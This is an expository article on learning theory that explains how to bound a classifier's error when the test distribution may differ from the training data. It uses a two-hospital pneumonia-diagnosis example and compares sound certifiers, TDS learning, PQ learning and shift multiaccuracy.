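# Certifying a Learner's Error When the Test Distribution May Have Changed

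## What an error certificate is, and how a shift breaks it

An error certificate is an upper bound on how often a trained predictor will be wrong. A procedure called the certifier calculates it from data. For example, a hospital that installs a program for spotting pneumonia in chest X-rays would like a guarantee that the program errs on no more than, say, 9% of patients. Statisticians can easily provide one when future patients resemble those whose records were used in the calculation. But if the program moves to another city, or the hospital starts to admit people it used to send elsewhere, the bound may no longer hold, even though the program hasn't changed. Such a difference between the training data and the data the predictor is later used on (the test data) is called a *distribution shift*.

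### Terms, and two hospitals

In *Efficiently Certifiable Guarantees for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos illustrates the problem with two hospitals. Hospital A has patient records and treatment outcomes. Hospital B has only patient records, and someone must use A's data to decide how to treat B's patients. If we change the task from treatment to diagnosis, each chest X-ray is an *input*, and "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" is its *label*.

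A *learner* is a procedure that takes labelled examples and outputs a *predictor*, which assigns a label to any new X-ray. The *marginal* is the probability distribution of the X-rays that arrive at a hospital, without their labels. The *labelling rule* connects X-rays to labels. In the simplest case it is a function of the image, but if identical images can come from a sick patient and a healthy one, it gives a probability instead. The predictor's *error* is the probability that it mislabels a randomly chosen patient. Error depends on both the predictor and the distribution, so the same predictor can have different errors at A and B.

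Learners usually search a limited *class of rules*. Suppose the program takes two measurements from each X-ray and separates sick from healthy with a straight line. These lines form a class, the two-dimensional case of *halfspaces*. The *VC dimension* measures a class's flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Lines can label three points in all eight ways if the points are not on one line, but no four points in the plane can be labeled in all sixteen ways, so the VC dimension here is 3. A more flexible class requires more data to find a good rule, or to compare two hospitals on every rule in the class.

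A problem is *realizable* if some rule in the class labels all the data correctly. *Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) considers only realizable problems. Without that assumption, the setting is *agnostic*, and the learner can only aim to come close to the best rule in the class, whose error nobody knows in advance.

### The certificate from held-out data

The standard method, which Langford (2005) sets out in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, is to keep some labelled examples away from the learner. Hospital A sets aside 1,000 labelled X-rays, trains the predictor on the rest, then runs it on the 1,000 and counts 50 errors. Each held-out X-ray acts as a toss of a biased coin whose chance of "error" is the predictor's true error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a count can stray: with m tosses, the probability that the observed rate falls short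 of the true rate by t or more is at most exp(−2mt²). Set that probability equal to a tolerated failure rate δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ observed error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.039, so the 95% certificate is 5% + 3.9%, or about 8.9%.

Hoeffding's inequality is convenient, but its bound is somewhat looser than necessary. The exact binomial calculation, which Langford recommends, gives about 6.3% for the same data. He also warns against the common shortcut of taking the observed rate plus or minus two standard deviations. If the predictor makes no errors on the held-out set, that interval has zero width, whereas the correct 95% bound for no errors in 1,000 is about 0.3%.

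The bound does not depend on the class of rules, how the learner works or the form of the marginal. A guarantee like this, which holds for every distribution of the inputs, is *distribution-free*. The learner must still choose its predictor without seeing the held-out examples, and the examples must come independently from one distribution, which Langford calls "the only unverifiable assumption we make". That distribution can be anything, but the held-out patients and the future patients must both come from it.

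### The same certificate at Hospital B

Suppose the predictor's true error at Hospital A really is 5%, and the hospital exports it to B with the certificate of 8.9%. Nine in ten of B's patients are like A's. The rest belong to a group absent from A's records, say people over eighty, and on them the predictor errs 60% of the time. Its error at B is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%,

and the certificate is false. The 5% chance of failure that the bound allows for played no part in this. That allowance covers an unlucky draw of held-out patients at A, and the draw at A was fine.

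With these error rates, the certificate fails once the new group makes up more than about 7% of patients. More data from A makes the certificate easier to break. With 100,000 held-out X-rays and the same 5% error rate, the bound tightens to 5.4%, and a new group making up less than 1% of patients is enough to falsify it.

Medical studies have found drops of this size and larger. *NeuroPlast* (2026) reports that the error of a skin-cancer classifier built on images from Vienna rose from 18.3% on that collection to 34.8% on images from Barcelona. The share of melanomas it caught fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. In the same paper, a chest X-ray model trained on images of children in Guangzhou saw its error rise from 2.1% to 20.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still found nearly all the pneumonia, but it also flagged about four in ten normal images. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial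 intelligence in radiology* (2025), a review of six studies, includes a case similar to the invented group above, in which a network's false alarm rate rose from 6% to 30% on a cohort of older trauma patients while its sensitivity hardly changed.

The damage varies a good deal, though. Another classifier in that review lost about one percentage point of accuracy between hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, compared pneumonia models across three American hospital systems and found significantly worse performance outside the home system in three of five comparisons. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. A model from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.750 on its own data, 0.695 at Mount Sinai and 0.725 in Indiana.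 The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a real drop there. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, by Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), models from Duke University lost 0.12 of AUC on average when predicting malignancy at two outside sites, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so this drop is also uncertain. The evidence is much stronger for the models' other task, classifying the edges of a mass, where the main model's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.63 and 0.70 at the outside sites.

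Zech and colleagues also trained a network to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both NIH and Mount Sinai. The two marginals are therefore almost perfectly distinguishable, yet the pneumonia models got only moderately worse between them. A certifier that raises an alarm at any visible difference would do so at almost every new hospital.

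A single error figure for Hospital B can hide large differences between patients. The 10.5% above is an average over patients for whom the predictor works as well as claimed and patients for whom it is worse than a coin toss. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, break down such averages by scoring how closely each outside patient resembles the development data. In Dutch records of mortality after heart-valve implantation, they found acceptable overall results that masked poor ones in particular subgroups, and poor overall results where the model did as well on some subgroups as it had in the development setting.

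### Which part of the distribution has changed

By 2012 dataset shift had about half a dozen names in the literature, and Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize the terms in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y can be written as P(y|x)·P(x), where P(y|x) is the labelling rule and P(x) is the marginal. In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. For example, B has older patients, but any given X-ray would receive the same diagnosis at either hospital. In *concept shift*, P(x) stays the same and P(y|x) changes. For example, B's doctors might diagnose pneumonia in some cases where A's doctors would diagnose something else. The X-rays themselves may look exactly as they did before, in which case no amount of unlabelled data from B will reveal the difference.

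Datasets labelled in different ways are easy to find. In the study by Zech and colleagues, curators had labelled the Indiana images by hand, while two different language-processing programs had extracted the labels for the other two systems from radiologists' reports.

Diagnosis is a further complication because the disease causes the image. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for problems in which the inputs determine the label. For medicine they define *prior probability shift*, in which the share of sick patients changes but sickness looks the same. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. Suppose some shadow on the lung appears in 80% of pneumonia cases and 5% of others. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has pneumonia with probability 89% at Mount Sinai and 14% in Indiana. The best diagnosis for the same X-ray is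 therefore different in the two places, so the labelling rule P(y|x) has changed, although the disease has not. A change in prevalence leaves the rule unchanged only if the image determines the diagnosis with certainty. It is then covariate shift in the broad sense that learning theorists use, which ignores the direction of causation.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows why Hospital A's data cannot settle which heading the over-eighties at Hospital B fall under. A conditional probability P(y|x) has a definite value only where inputs occur. A has no patients over eighty, so its labelling rule for them can be anything, and comparing B's rule with it means comparing with an arbitrary number. Chen and Xia instead pair each test input with nearby training inputs and compare the labels within pairs, which requires labels from both hospitals. Learning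 theory usually assumes that a single rule covers both hospitals.

### What the certifier has to work with

What a certifier can guarantee depends on its data. It needs at least labelled training examples, and with only those it can issue the held-out certificate for A but can't certify anything about B.

Unlabelled test inputs are usually easy to get, since B has its X-rays on file. With them the certifier can compare the two marginals and find, for instance, that a tenth of B's patients are older than anyone at A. But it can't tell whether the predictor errs on 60% of those patients or on none, because the X-rays would be the same either way. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study this combination of labelled training data and unlabelled test data, with medical models among their motivating cases. Some assumption has to relate B's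 labels to A's. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that the usual measure of this relationship, the smallest sum of training and test error that a single rule can reach, cannot in general be estimated without test labels.

Other formulations allow some test labels, so Hoeffding's inequality applies at B as well as at A. If B's doctors label 100 randomly chosen X-rays and the predictor gets 10 wrong, the 95% bound is about 22%. This bound is valid however the two hospitals differ, but its margin is about 12 points. To shrink the margin to A's 3.9 points, B would have to label 1,000 X-rays, in effect repeating A's validation study, and so would every hospital after it. In a less familiar formulation, which Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) consider in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution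 Shift*, learners can ask for the labels of training-domain inputs of their own choosing before the test data arrive.

### A second hospital, or a wrong guess about the first

The problem arises most obviously in the move from Hospital A to Hospital B, but it can also arise at A alone if someone has designed the learner for a marginal distribution that A's data may not have.

Learners are often tailored to a particular input distribution. When Rubinfeld and Vasilyan wrote *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022), every known method for agnostically learning halfspaces in n dimensions under every input distribution took time exponential in n. If the inputs are Gaussian, the time falls to roughly n raised to the power 1/ε², where ε is the excess error one will tolerate. Anyone who uses the faster method therefore assumes that the inputs are Gaussian. Rubinfeld and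 Vasilyan proposed pairing each such learner with a test of its assumption, so that the user can trust the learner's output whenever the data pass.

As Klivans and colleagues point out, the held-out certificate makes such a test unnecessary at Hospital A in the realizable setting, because the best rule has no errors and a low held-out error is enough to show that the learner succeeded. In the agnostic setting, the held-out error may be 20% without showing how well the best rule in the class does. If the best rule's error is 19%, the learner did its job, but if it is 2%, the assumption failed and so did the learner. Hospital B has no labels to hold out, so after a move there the certificate is unavailable even in the realizable setting.

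Dughmi and Pour study the tailored learner in the realizable setting and make the question hard again by requiring the certificate before any labels are collected. The certifier sees only unlabelled inputs, and its bound must be sound for every marginal the learner might face, including those it was not designed for. In their example there are n possible inputs, and every rule in the class gives all but √n of them the same label. Take n = 10,000, with 100 exceptions. If all inputs are equally likely, a learner that looks at one labelled example and repeats its label everywhere has an expected error of about 2%. If the marginal puts half its weight on the 100 exceptions, the same learner is wrong half the time. Their sequel, *Relatively Smart II* (2026), shows more generally that when the data cannot distinguish the intended marginal from another on which the learner does badly, the certifier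 has to allow for the other marginal, which raises the certified error. In the example, one label is enough to predict well when all inputs are equally likely, but certifying that low error takes on the order of √n unlabelled inputs, about a hundred here, because that is how many it takes to tell the two marginals apart.

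## Stating what the certificate promises

A certifier that must allow for every marginal consistent with the data could always output 100%. That bound would always be true, since no predictor errs on more than 100% of patients, but it would be uninformative. A certifier that always outputs 6% gives a true and useful bound at Hospital A, where the predictor errs on 5% of patients, but a false one at Hospital B, where it errs on 10.5%.

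The constant 1 is *sound*, meaning that the bound is not below the true error, whatever the test distribution. The constant 6% is *complete*, meaning that it gives a useful bound when there is no shift. A certifier can have either property without looking at the data, so a good definition must require both. The two properties are in tension, because a certifier that gives a small bound on A's data must also give it wherever the data look like A's. Four definitions in the literature combine the two requirements, and a hospital that confused one with another could badly misread its certificate.

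### A number calculated from unlabelled inputs

Dughmi and Pour define a certifier that outputs a number. Take a learner and a class of rules, one of which labels all the data correctly. The learner's error rate ε(D, m) on a marginal D is its expected error after m labelled examples from D, under whichever rule in the class makes that error largest. The certifier C sees a sample S of m unlabelled inputs from D and outputs a number between 0 and 1. It is sound if

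E[C(S)] ≥ ε(D, m)

for every sample size m and every admissible marginal D. The admissible marginals are a family that one fixes in advance. If the family contains a single marginal, the certifier can output the learner's error rate on it without looking at the data. A larger family makes soundness harder to achieve.

Completeness is defined using a benchmark. An error rate is *certifiable* at D if some learner, possibly one designed for D alone, has a sound certifier whose expected output at D is no higher than that rate. The certifier may be useless on every other distribution. In one of Dughmi and Pour's proofs, the learner always predicts the most frequent label in its training data, and the certifier checks whether the inputs look uniformly distributed. If they do, it outputs three times the share of inputs that carry the rarer label, and otherwise it outputs 1. If that share is 1%,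 the certifier usually outputs 3% on uniform data. Its average output is at most 4%, because the check occasionally fails by chance and the certifier then outputs 1.

The guarantee concerns the certifier's expected output, so a single output can be far too low. Suppose the learner's error rate at Hospital B is 10.5%, and the certifier outputs 5% on nine out of ten samples of B's patients and 60% on the tenth. The average output is 10.5%, so the certifier is sound at B, but nine times out of ten B would receive a bound less than half the true rate. Dughmi and Pour chose expectations for convenience and note that standard arguments turn their results into high-probability ones. For example, someone with plenty of unlabelled inputs can run the certifier on k separate samples, average the outputs and add √(ln(1/δ)/(2k)), the margin from Hoeffding's inequality. With 150 samples, the margin at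 95% confidence is 10 percentage points. Even then, the result bounds only the learner's average error over possible training sets, and a particular hospital's predictor can be worse.

This definition assumes that training and test data both come from D, so it covers a wrong guess about Hospital A but not a move to Hospital B.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole test set

The move from one hospital to another needs a definition with two distributions. In TDS learning, short for testable learning with distribution shift, the output is a decision instead of a number. Klivans and colleagues set it out in 2024. Fix a class of rules, an error level ε, a failure probability δ and a training marginal D. The learner receives labelled examples from D and unlabelled inputs from a test distribution, which can be anything. In the realizable version, one rule in the class gives the correct labels for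 both. The learner either rejects, or accepts and outputs a predictor, subject to two conditions:

- **Soundness.** With probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, its predictor's test error is at most ε.
- **Completeness.** If the test marginal equals D, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

A TDS learner can be read as a certifier that outputs ε when it accepts and 1 when it rejects. In a distribution-free variant, the same conditions hold for every training marginal.

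Soundness limits the chance that the learner accepts *and* the predictor is bad, but not the chance that the predictor is bad given that the learner has accepted. With δ = 5%, a learner can reject 96 of every 100 samples from a badly shifted hospital and accept the other four with a poor predictor each time. It meets the condition even though all of its acceptances are wrong.

When no rule labels everything correctly, the guarantee is weaker. Klivans and colleagues bound the error of an accepted predictor by ψ(λ) + ε. Here λ is the *joint error*, the smallest sum of training and test error that a single rule can reach, and ψ is some function of it, usually a constant multiple. Because λ depends on the missing test labels, the learner no longer knows the bound's value when it accepts.

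Stavropoulos writes the usual bound as λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in the class, and points out that it is weak even without a shift. Suppose B is an exact copy of A, and the best rule errs on 10% of patients at each. Then λ is 20%, and the bound is 30% + ε, although an ordinary agnostic learner would promise 10% + ε. He keeps the completeness condition and replaces soundness with a new one. An accepted predictor h must satisfy, for every rule f in the class,

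disagreement of h with f on test inputs ≤ training error of f + ε.

The learner has the data to estimate both sides of the condition. Under this condition, h disagrees on test inputs with the rule that attains λ at most as often as that rule errs in training, plus ε. That rule disagrees with the true test labels as often as it errs in testing. Adding the two shows that h has a test error of at most λ + ε, so the promised bound in the example falls from 30% to 20%. However, h may have to choose some of its labels at random. Stavropoulos also shows how to build an ordinary agnostic learner efficiently from any learner that meets the new condition, which nobody had done for the old one.

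### Rejecting single inputs

If only a tenth of B's patients are unlike A's, the hospital might prefer to keep the program for the other nine tenths. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, defined *PQ learning* for such cases. P is the training marginal and Q the test marginal, both arbitrary, and one rule in the class labels both. From labelled inputs of P and unlabelled inputs of Q, the learner produces a predictor and a *selector*, which decides for each input whether to classify it or reject it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

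(share of P that the selector rejects) + (share of Q that the selector keeps and the predictor mislabels) ≤ ε.

More recent papers, including the 2026 paper by Klivans and colleagues, bound each of the two quantities separately by ε, which allows a total of up to 2ε.

The certificate limits rejections at the old hospital instead of the new one because no limit on test rejections could hold for every Q. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of learning an interval on a line, where points inside are positive and points outside are negative. On each side, the label is unknown in the gap between the outermost positive training example and the nearest negative one. All the test inputs may fall into these gaps, in which case a selector should reject them all.

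The limit on training rejections still rules out a selector that rejects everything. The more alike P and Q are, the more tightly it also limits rejections on test inputs. The share of Q that the selector rejects is at most the share of P that it rejects plus the *total variation distance* between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The over-eighties at B make this distance 10%, so a selector that rejects 1% of A's patients rejects at most 11% of B's.

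PQ learning counts errors as a share of all test inputs, including the rejected ones. If ε is 5% and the selector keeps only a fifth of B's patients, up to a quarter of those it keeps may receive the wrong diagnosis.

### Testing the assumption behind a learner

The oldest use of "testable" in this literature involves no second hospital. In the pairs that Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proposed, the tester outputs "yes" or "no" to the learner's assumption that the marginal is some known D. They require two things of each pair:

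- **Composability.** On any distribution of labelled examples for which the tester outputs "yes" with probability at least 1/4, the learner produces, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor whose error is at most opt + ε.
- **Completeness.** If the marginal is D, the tester outputs "yes" with probability at least 3/4.

The exact constants don't matter, since one can run the tester repeatedly and count the answers. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) combines the tester and learner into one algorithm that either rejects or outputs a predictor, with a single failure probability for both conditions. The tester is allowed to use labels, although Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's testers ignore them.

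This promise is relative to the best rule in the class. An accepted predictor may err on 25% of patients, as long as no rule in the class does much better. Acceptance alone therefore does not bound the predictor's error, but the held-out labels at Hospital A do. Acceptance then shows that no other rule in the class would have reduced that error by more than ε.

| Definition | Output | Data | When it may refuse | Soundness |
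|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound certifier | A number from 0 to 1 | Unlabelled inputs from one marginal | It may output 1 on any sample, but the benchmark counts its average output at the intended marginal | In expectation |
| TDS learning | A predictor, or rejection of the whole test set | Labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs | Whenever the two marginals differ | With probability at least 1 − δ |
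| PQ learning | A predictor and a selector | Labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs | On any single input, if the selector rejects at most a share ε of training inputs | With probability at least 1 − δ |
| Testable agnostic learning | A predictor, or rejection of the data | Labelled examples from one distribution | Whenever the marginal is not the assumed one | With probability at least 1 − δ |

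### What held-out labels can settle

In the realizable setting, where the best rule makes no errors, we can satisfy the definition of testable learning by using held-out labels, without separately testing the assumption about the marginal. We run the learner with target error ε/2, measure its predictor's error on enough fresh labelled examples, and reject if the observed error is above 3ε/4. If the assumption holds, the true error is at most ε/2 and the predictor very probably passes. If the predictor passes, its true error is very probably below ε, which is all the definition requires in this setting.

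In the agnostic setting this check fails, because the same held-out error can require a "yes" under completeness or a "no" under composability, depending on the unknown error of the best rule.

The check cannot be used after a shift, even if a perfect rule exists. Klivans and colleagues proved that, in general, no other efficient procedure can replace it. Their example is the class of monotone functions of d yes-or-no features, in which changing a feature from "no" to "yes" can never turn a positive label into a negative one. With uniformly distributed inputs, known algorithms learn this class in time roughly exponential in √d, and held-out labels are enough to confirm the result. But once d is large, a TDS learner with ε and δ of at most 0.1 needs at least 2^(0.04d) training examples or as many test inputs, a number that doubles with every 25 additional features.

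### Making failure rarer without test labels

A learner that fails one time in ten is not much use to a hospital. In ordinary agnostic learning, the standard way to reduce the chance of failure is to run the learner several times on fresh data, compare the resulting predictors on held-out examples, and keep the best. Comparing a TDS learner's predictors this way would require labelled patients from B, and there are none. The hospital may therefore have several accepted predictors, most of them good, but it can't tell which ones are good.

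In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Klivans and colleagues solve this with a majority vote. Their procedure runs the learner T times, each time on fresh data, and rejects if most runs reject. Otherwise, it takes the first T/2 accepted predictors and gives each test input the label that most of them output. Making T proportional to ln(1/(εδ)) reduces the failure probability to δ, but weakens the error bound. If a good predictor is one that errs on at most a share η of test inputs, the majority vote is guaranteed only to err on at most 4η.

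The factor of four arises because good predictors can make the same mistakes. Call an input hard if a randomly chosen good predictor mislabels it with probability above 1/3. Hard inputs make up at most 3η of the test distribution, since otherwise they alone would raise the average error of good predictors above η. The vote may get all of them wrong. On any other input, a run yields a good predictor with probability at least 0.9, and a good predictor is right with probability at least 2/3, so each vote is right with probability at least 0.6. Because the votes are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong falls exponentially with T, and enough runs bring the error on these inputs below η.

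This argument has a small gap. The 0.9 applies to all runs, and the share of good predictors among the *accepted* ones can be lower, as with the four acceptances from the badly shifted hospital. But the vote takes place only if at least half of the runs accept, so about 80% or more of the accepted predictors are good, and 0.8 × 2/3 is still more than one half.

In the realizable setting, more data is enough to offset the factor of four, because one can run the original learner with a target error of ε/4. In the agnostic setting, η includes ψ(λ), and more data does not reduce λ for a given pair of hospitals. If ψ(λ) is 20%, the error bound after the vote is at least 80%, which is worse than guessing.

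### Harmless shifts

The main weakness of TDS learning is that it guarantees acceptance only if the two marginals are exactly equal. Suppose a tenth of A's patients are children and the predictor never errs on them. Its error is then zero at a children's hospital with patients like these, but a TDS learner may still reject the whole test set.

The definition does indirectly limit how often a learner can reject when the shift is tiny. If the learner uses m test inputs and the total variation distance between the marginals is θ, the probability of acceptance can fall by at most mθ. With δ = 5% and 1,000 test inputs, the learner still accepts with probability at least 85% after a shift of 0.01%. With 10,000 test inputs, the same calculation gives no guarantee. Some learners can accept more test marginals than the definition requires. Klivans and colleagues note that their learner for halfspaces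 whose boundary passes through the origin can be made to accept a broad family of test marginals that includes the Gaussian.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) introduced a stronger definition, *tolerant* TDS learning, under which the learner must also accept when the marginals are close in total variation distance. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) also studies this definition. Tolerance would not help the children's hospital, because its marginal is at a total variation distance of 90% from A's.

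PQ learning gives the children's hospital a better guarantee than TDS learning does. If the selector rejects at most 1% of A's patients, it rejects at most a tenth of the children, even if every rejected patient is a child, and the hospital can use the program for the rest. Klivans and colleagues proved in 2026 that the distribution-free versions of TDS and PQ learning are nevertheless computationally equivalent.

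## Choosing the assumption that ties test labels to training labels

TDS learning and PQ learning, the two definitions that cover a move to Hospital B, both assume that one rule labels the patients of both hospitals correctly, or at least that some rule does fairly well at both. A certifier without access to B's labels needs such an assumption but can't check whether it holds.

### Two worlds with the same data

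Suppose the program exported from Hospital A is either right about every patient at Hospital B or wrong about every patient, and that B's X-rays and A's records are the same in both cases. A certifier that has only these data outputs the same error bounds with the same probabilities in both cases. If the program is always wrong, a sound certifier must output 100%, except with the small probability of failure it is allowed. It must therefore output 100% just as often when the program is always right.

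*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that one can determine an arbitrary classifier's test accuracy only if the labelled training distribution, the test marginal and the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible labelling rule for the test data. So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. An upper bound on the error requires a little less, because the classifier need only have low error under every labelling rule that remains possible.

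Covariate shift assumes that identical X-rays receive the same diagnosis at both hospitals. This rules out most of the alternative labellings, but it doesn't constrain the labels of X-rays unlike any at A. Suppose 20% of B's X-rays are of that kind and the program makes no mistakes on the rest. The evidence is consistent with the program being right about all of that 20% or wrong about all of it, so no sound bound for this program can be below 20%. (A predictor that tossed a coin for each unfamiliar patient would err on 10% of B's patients in either case.) In the earlier example, where a tenth of B's patients were over eighty and the program erred on 5% of the others, the same reasoning gives a lowest sound bound of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%, while the true error was 10.5%.

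Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift does not guarantee low error at B, even when the two marginals look alike, unless some rule in the class does well at both hospitals. For example, suppose each X-ray yields a whole number. A's patients all have odd numbers and pneumonia, and B's all have even numbers and no pneumonia. A single function gives all the labels, so this is covariate shift. If the learner's rules are thresholds ("pneumonia above 500"), they can barely distinguish the odd numbers from the even ones. The rule "everyone has pneumonia" makes no errors at A and is wrong about every patient at B.

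The same paper gives a reason to avoid a popular remedy, giving more weight to those of A's records that resemble B's patients. It presents pairs of problems that a learner cannot tell apart using its data, where reweighting helps a great deal in one and does severe damage in the other.

### One rule for both hospitals

The most convenient assumption is that one rule in the class labels everyone correctly at both A and B (realizability). The true labels at B must then come from a rule in the class that agrees with all of A's labels. A valid bound on a predictor's error at B is the largest share of B's inputs on which it disagrees with any one such rule, plus a margin for sampling.

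How much this helps depends on the class. Suppose A's program scores each X-ray for cloudiness. A's healthy patients score below 4 and its sick patients score between 6 and 9, but 20% of B's patients score above 9. If the rules are thresholds, every rule that fits A's data labels these patients as sick, so they add nothing to the bound. If the rules are intervals ("pneumonia between 5 and some upper limit"), the upper limit could be anywhere above 9, and the bound is 20% again. Both classes contain rules that fit A's data perfectly, so the hospital can't use that data to choose between the classes.

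It is also not enough that A's inputs could in principle fall anywhere. Klivans and colleagues describe a halfspace in d dimensions whose boundary is √d from the centre of a Gaussian, in an unknown direction. With d = 20, less than 0.005% of A's patients lie beyond the boundary, so a thousand labelled patients will almost certainly all be healthy and give no information about the direction. If B's patients all lie far out on one side, they may all be sick or all be healthy, and in either case a single halfspace labels both A and B correctly.

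Labels from A can show that the assumption is false, for instance when two doctors give identical X-rays different diagnoses, but they can't confirm the part about B.

### A small joint error

When no rule is perfect, the usual substitute is to assume that the joint error λ is small, meaning that some rule has a low sum of training and test error. The classical bound of domain adaptation, the field that studies learning across such shifts, then holds for any predictor h:

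test error of h ≤ training error of h + λ + disc(h).

Here disc(h) is the discrepancy, the largest increase in h's disagreement with any rule in the class from training inputs to test inputs. Unlabeled samples from both input distributions are enough to estimate it.

The proof uses the rule f* that attains λ. If h mislabels a patient at B, then either f* mislabels that patient too or h disagrees with f*. So h's test error is at most the test error of f* plus the disagreement between h and f* on B's inputs. That disagreement is at most disc(h) higher than the disagreement on A's inputs. The disagreement on A's inputs is at most the training error of h plus the training error of f*. Since the training and test errors of f* sum to λ, h's test error is at most its training error plus λ plus disc(h). For example, a training error of 5%, a λ of 4% and a discrepancy of 3% give a bound of 12%.

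*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves a version that holds for every rule in the class at once and includes the sampling margin. For lines in the plane, with 10,000 unlabelled X-rays from each hospital and 95% confidence, that margin alone is 32 percentage points. A lemma in the paper justifies a margin half as large, but 16 points is still more than the other three terms combined in the example above.

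#### Why nobody can read λ off the data

Suppose B's X-rays have the same distribution as A's, and a rule f labels A's patients perfectly. If f also labels B's patients perfectly, λ is 0. If B's labels are the reverse of f's, every rule mislabels any given X-ray at exactly one hospital, so λ is 100%. The certifier has the same data whether λ is 0 or 100%.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports an analysis of how to estimate λ consistently once some test labels are available. But a certifier has little use for λ by then, because the same labels can be used to bound the predictor's test error directly with Hoeffding's inequality.

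Since λ is invisible, a method that reduces the visible terms of the bound may raise λ unnoticed. Stavropoulos points out that reweighting can raise it arbitrarily. Suppose 5% of A's X-rays come from portable scanners, a software fault has swapped the labels of only those X-rays, and B uses only portable scanners. A rule that diagnoses everyone correctly disagrees with 5% of A's labels and none of B's, so λ is 5%. Reweighting A's records so that only the portable ones count makes the marginals match. A rule that gets every portable X-ray backwards then has no training errors, so both visible terms are zero. But that rule misdiagnoses every patient at B, and λ under the new weights is 100%. The survey describes a similar problem with networks that learn a representation in which the two hospitals' inputs look alike.

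Some bounds avoid λ. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows that λ appears only because the proof uses f* as the intermediate rule. Using B's true labelling rule instead replaces λ with the disagreement between the two hospitals' labelling rules on A's patients, which is no easier to observe than λ.

#### Why the error cannot be much below λ

Klivans and colleagues proved that a TDS learner cannot avoid this dependence on λ when reversing all the labels of any rule in its class gives another rule in the class. In that case, no TDS learner with a finite amount of data can guarantee a test error of λ(1 − 2η) + ε, where η is any number below 1/2, ε is below η/2 and the failure probability is below 1/3.

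The proof compares the two cases above, in which B's X-rays are distributed like A's. If f labels both hospitals, λ is 0. The learner must usually accept because the marginals are equal, and its predictor errs on at most a share ε of B's patients, so it disagrees with f on at most that share. If B's labels are the reverse of f's, λ is 1. The learner gets the same data, so it still accepts and outputs the same predictor, which now has a test error of at least 1 − ε. The supposed guarantee would limit this error to 1 − 2η + ε. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.04, that limit is 84%, but the actual error is at least 96%.

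The argument also works when λ is well below 100%. Klivans and colleagues call the 100% case contrived, and nobody would expect to learn anything there. But if B's labels are reversed for only 5% of patients, the rule f shows that λ is at most 5%. The learner can't detect the change, so it outputs a predictor that errs on at least 5% − ε of B's patients. Therefore, even for small λ, no guarantee can be much below λ.

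Learners' error guarantees are higher. A learner that can compute the discrepancy reaches 2λ + ε, because the lowest training error in the class, opt, is never more than λ. All known algorithms for computing the discrepancy take exponential time, even for halfspaces. The general method of Klivans and colleagues avoids this computation but guarantees only 32λ + ε, which is useless unless λ is below about 3%. According to Stavropoulos, later work lowered the guarantee for efficient learners to λ + opt + ε.

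### Shift multiaccuracy

When A and B are identical, λ is 2·opt, so that guarantee becomes 3·opt + ε. This is why the previous section's example gave 30%, where an ordinary agnostic learner guarantees 10%.

A definition that allows an error of 3·opt might also describe a much easier task than ordinary learning. For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, a broad family of algorithms needs time exponential in 1/ε² to reach error opt + ε, but reaching 1.01·opt + ε takes only polynomial time.

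Stavropoulos's stricter condition for accepted predictors, from the previous section, limits their *shift multiaccuracy error* to ε:

SMAE(h) is the maximum, over all rules f in the class, of h's disagreement with f on test inputs minus f's training error.

Replacing B's inputs with A's gives the ordinary multiaccuracy error, MAE(h), which comes from research on algorithmic fairness. Two inequalities connect these quantities to the test error:

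SMAE(h) ≤ MAE(h) + disc(h),

test error of h ≤ SMAE(h) + λ.

The first holds because h's disagreement with any rule grows by at most disc(h) between the hospitals. The second follows from the previous section's argument about the rule that attains λ. Together they give

test error of h ≤ MAE(h) + λ + disc(h),

which is the classical bound with MAE(h) in place of the training error. MAE(h) is never larger than the training error, since h can disagree with f only where one of them is wrong. It can also be much smaller. A learner can bring it close to zero by calling an agnostic learner repeatedly, even if every rule in the class makes many errors.

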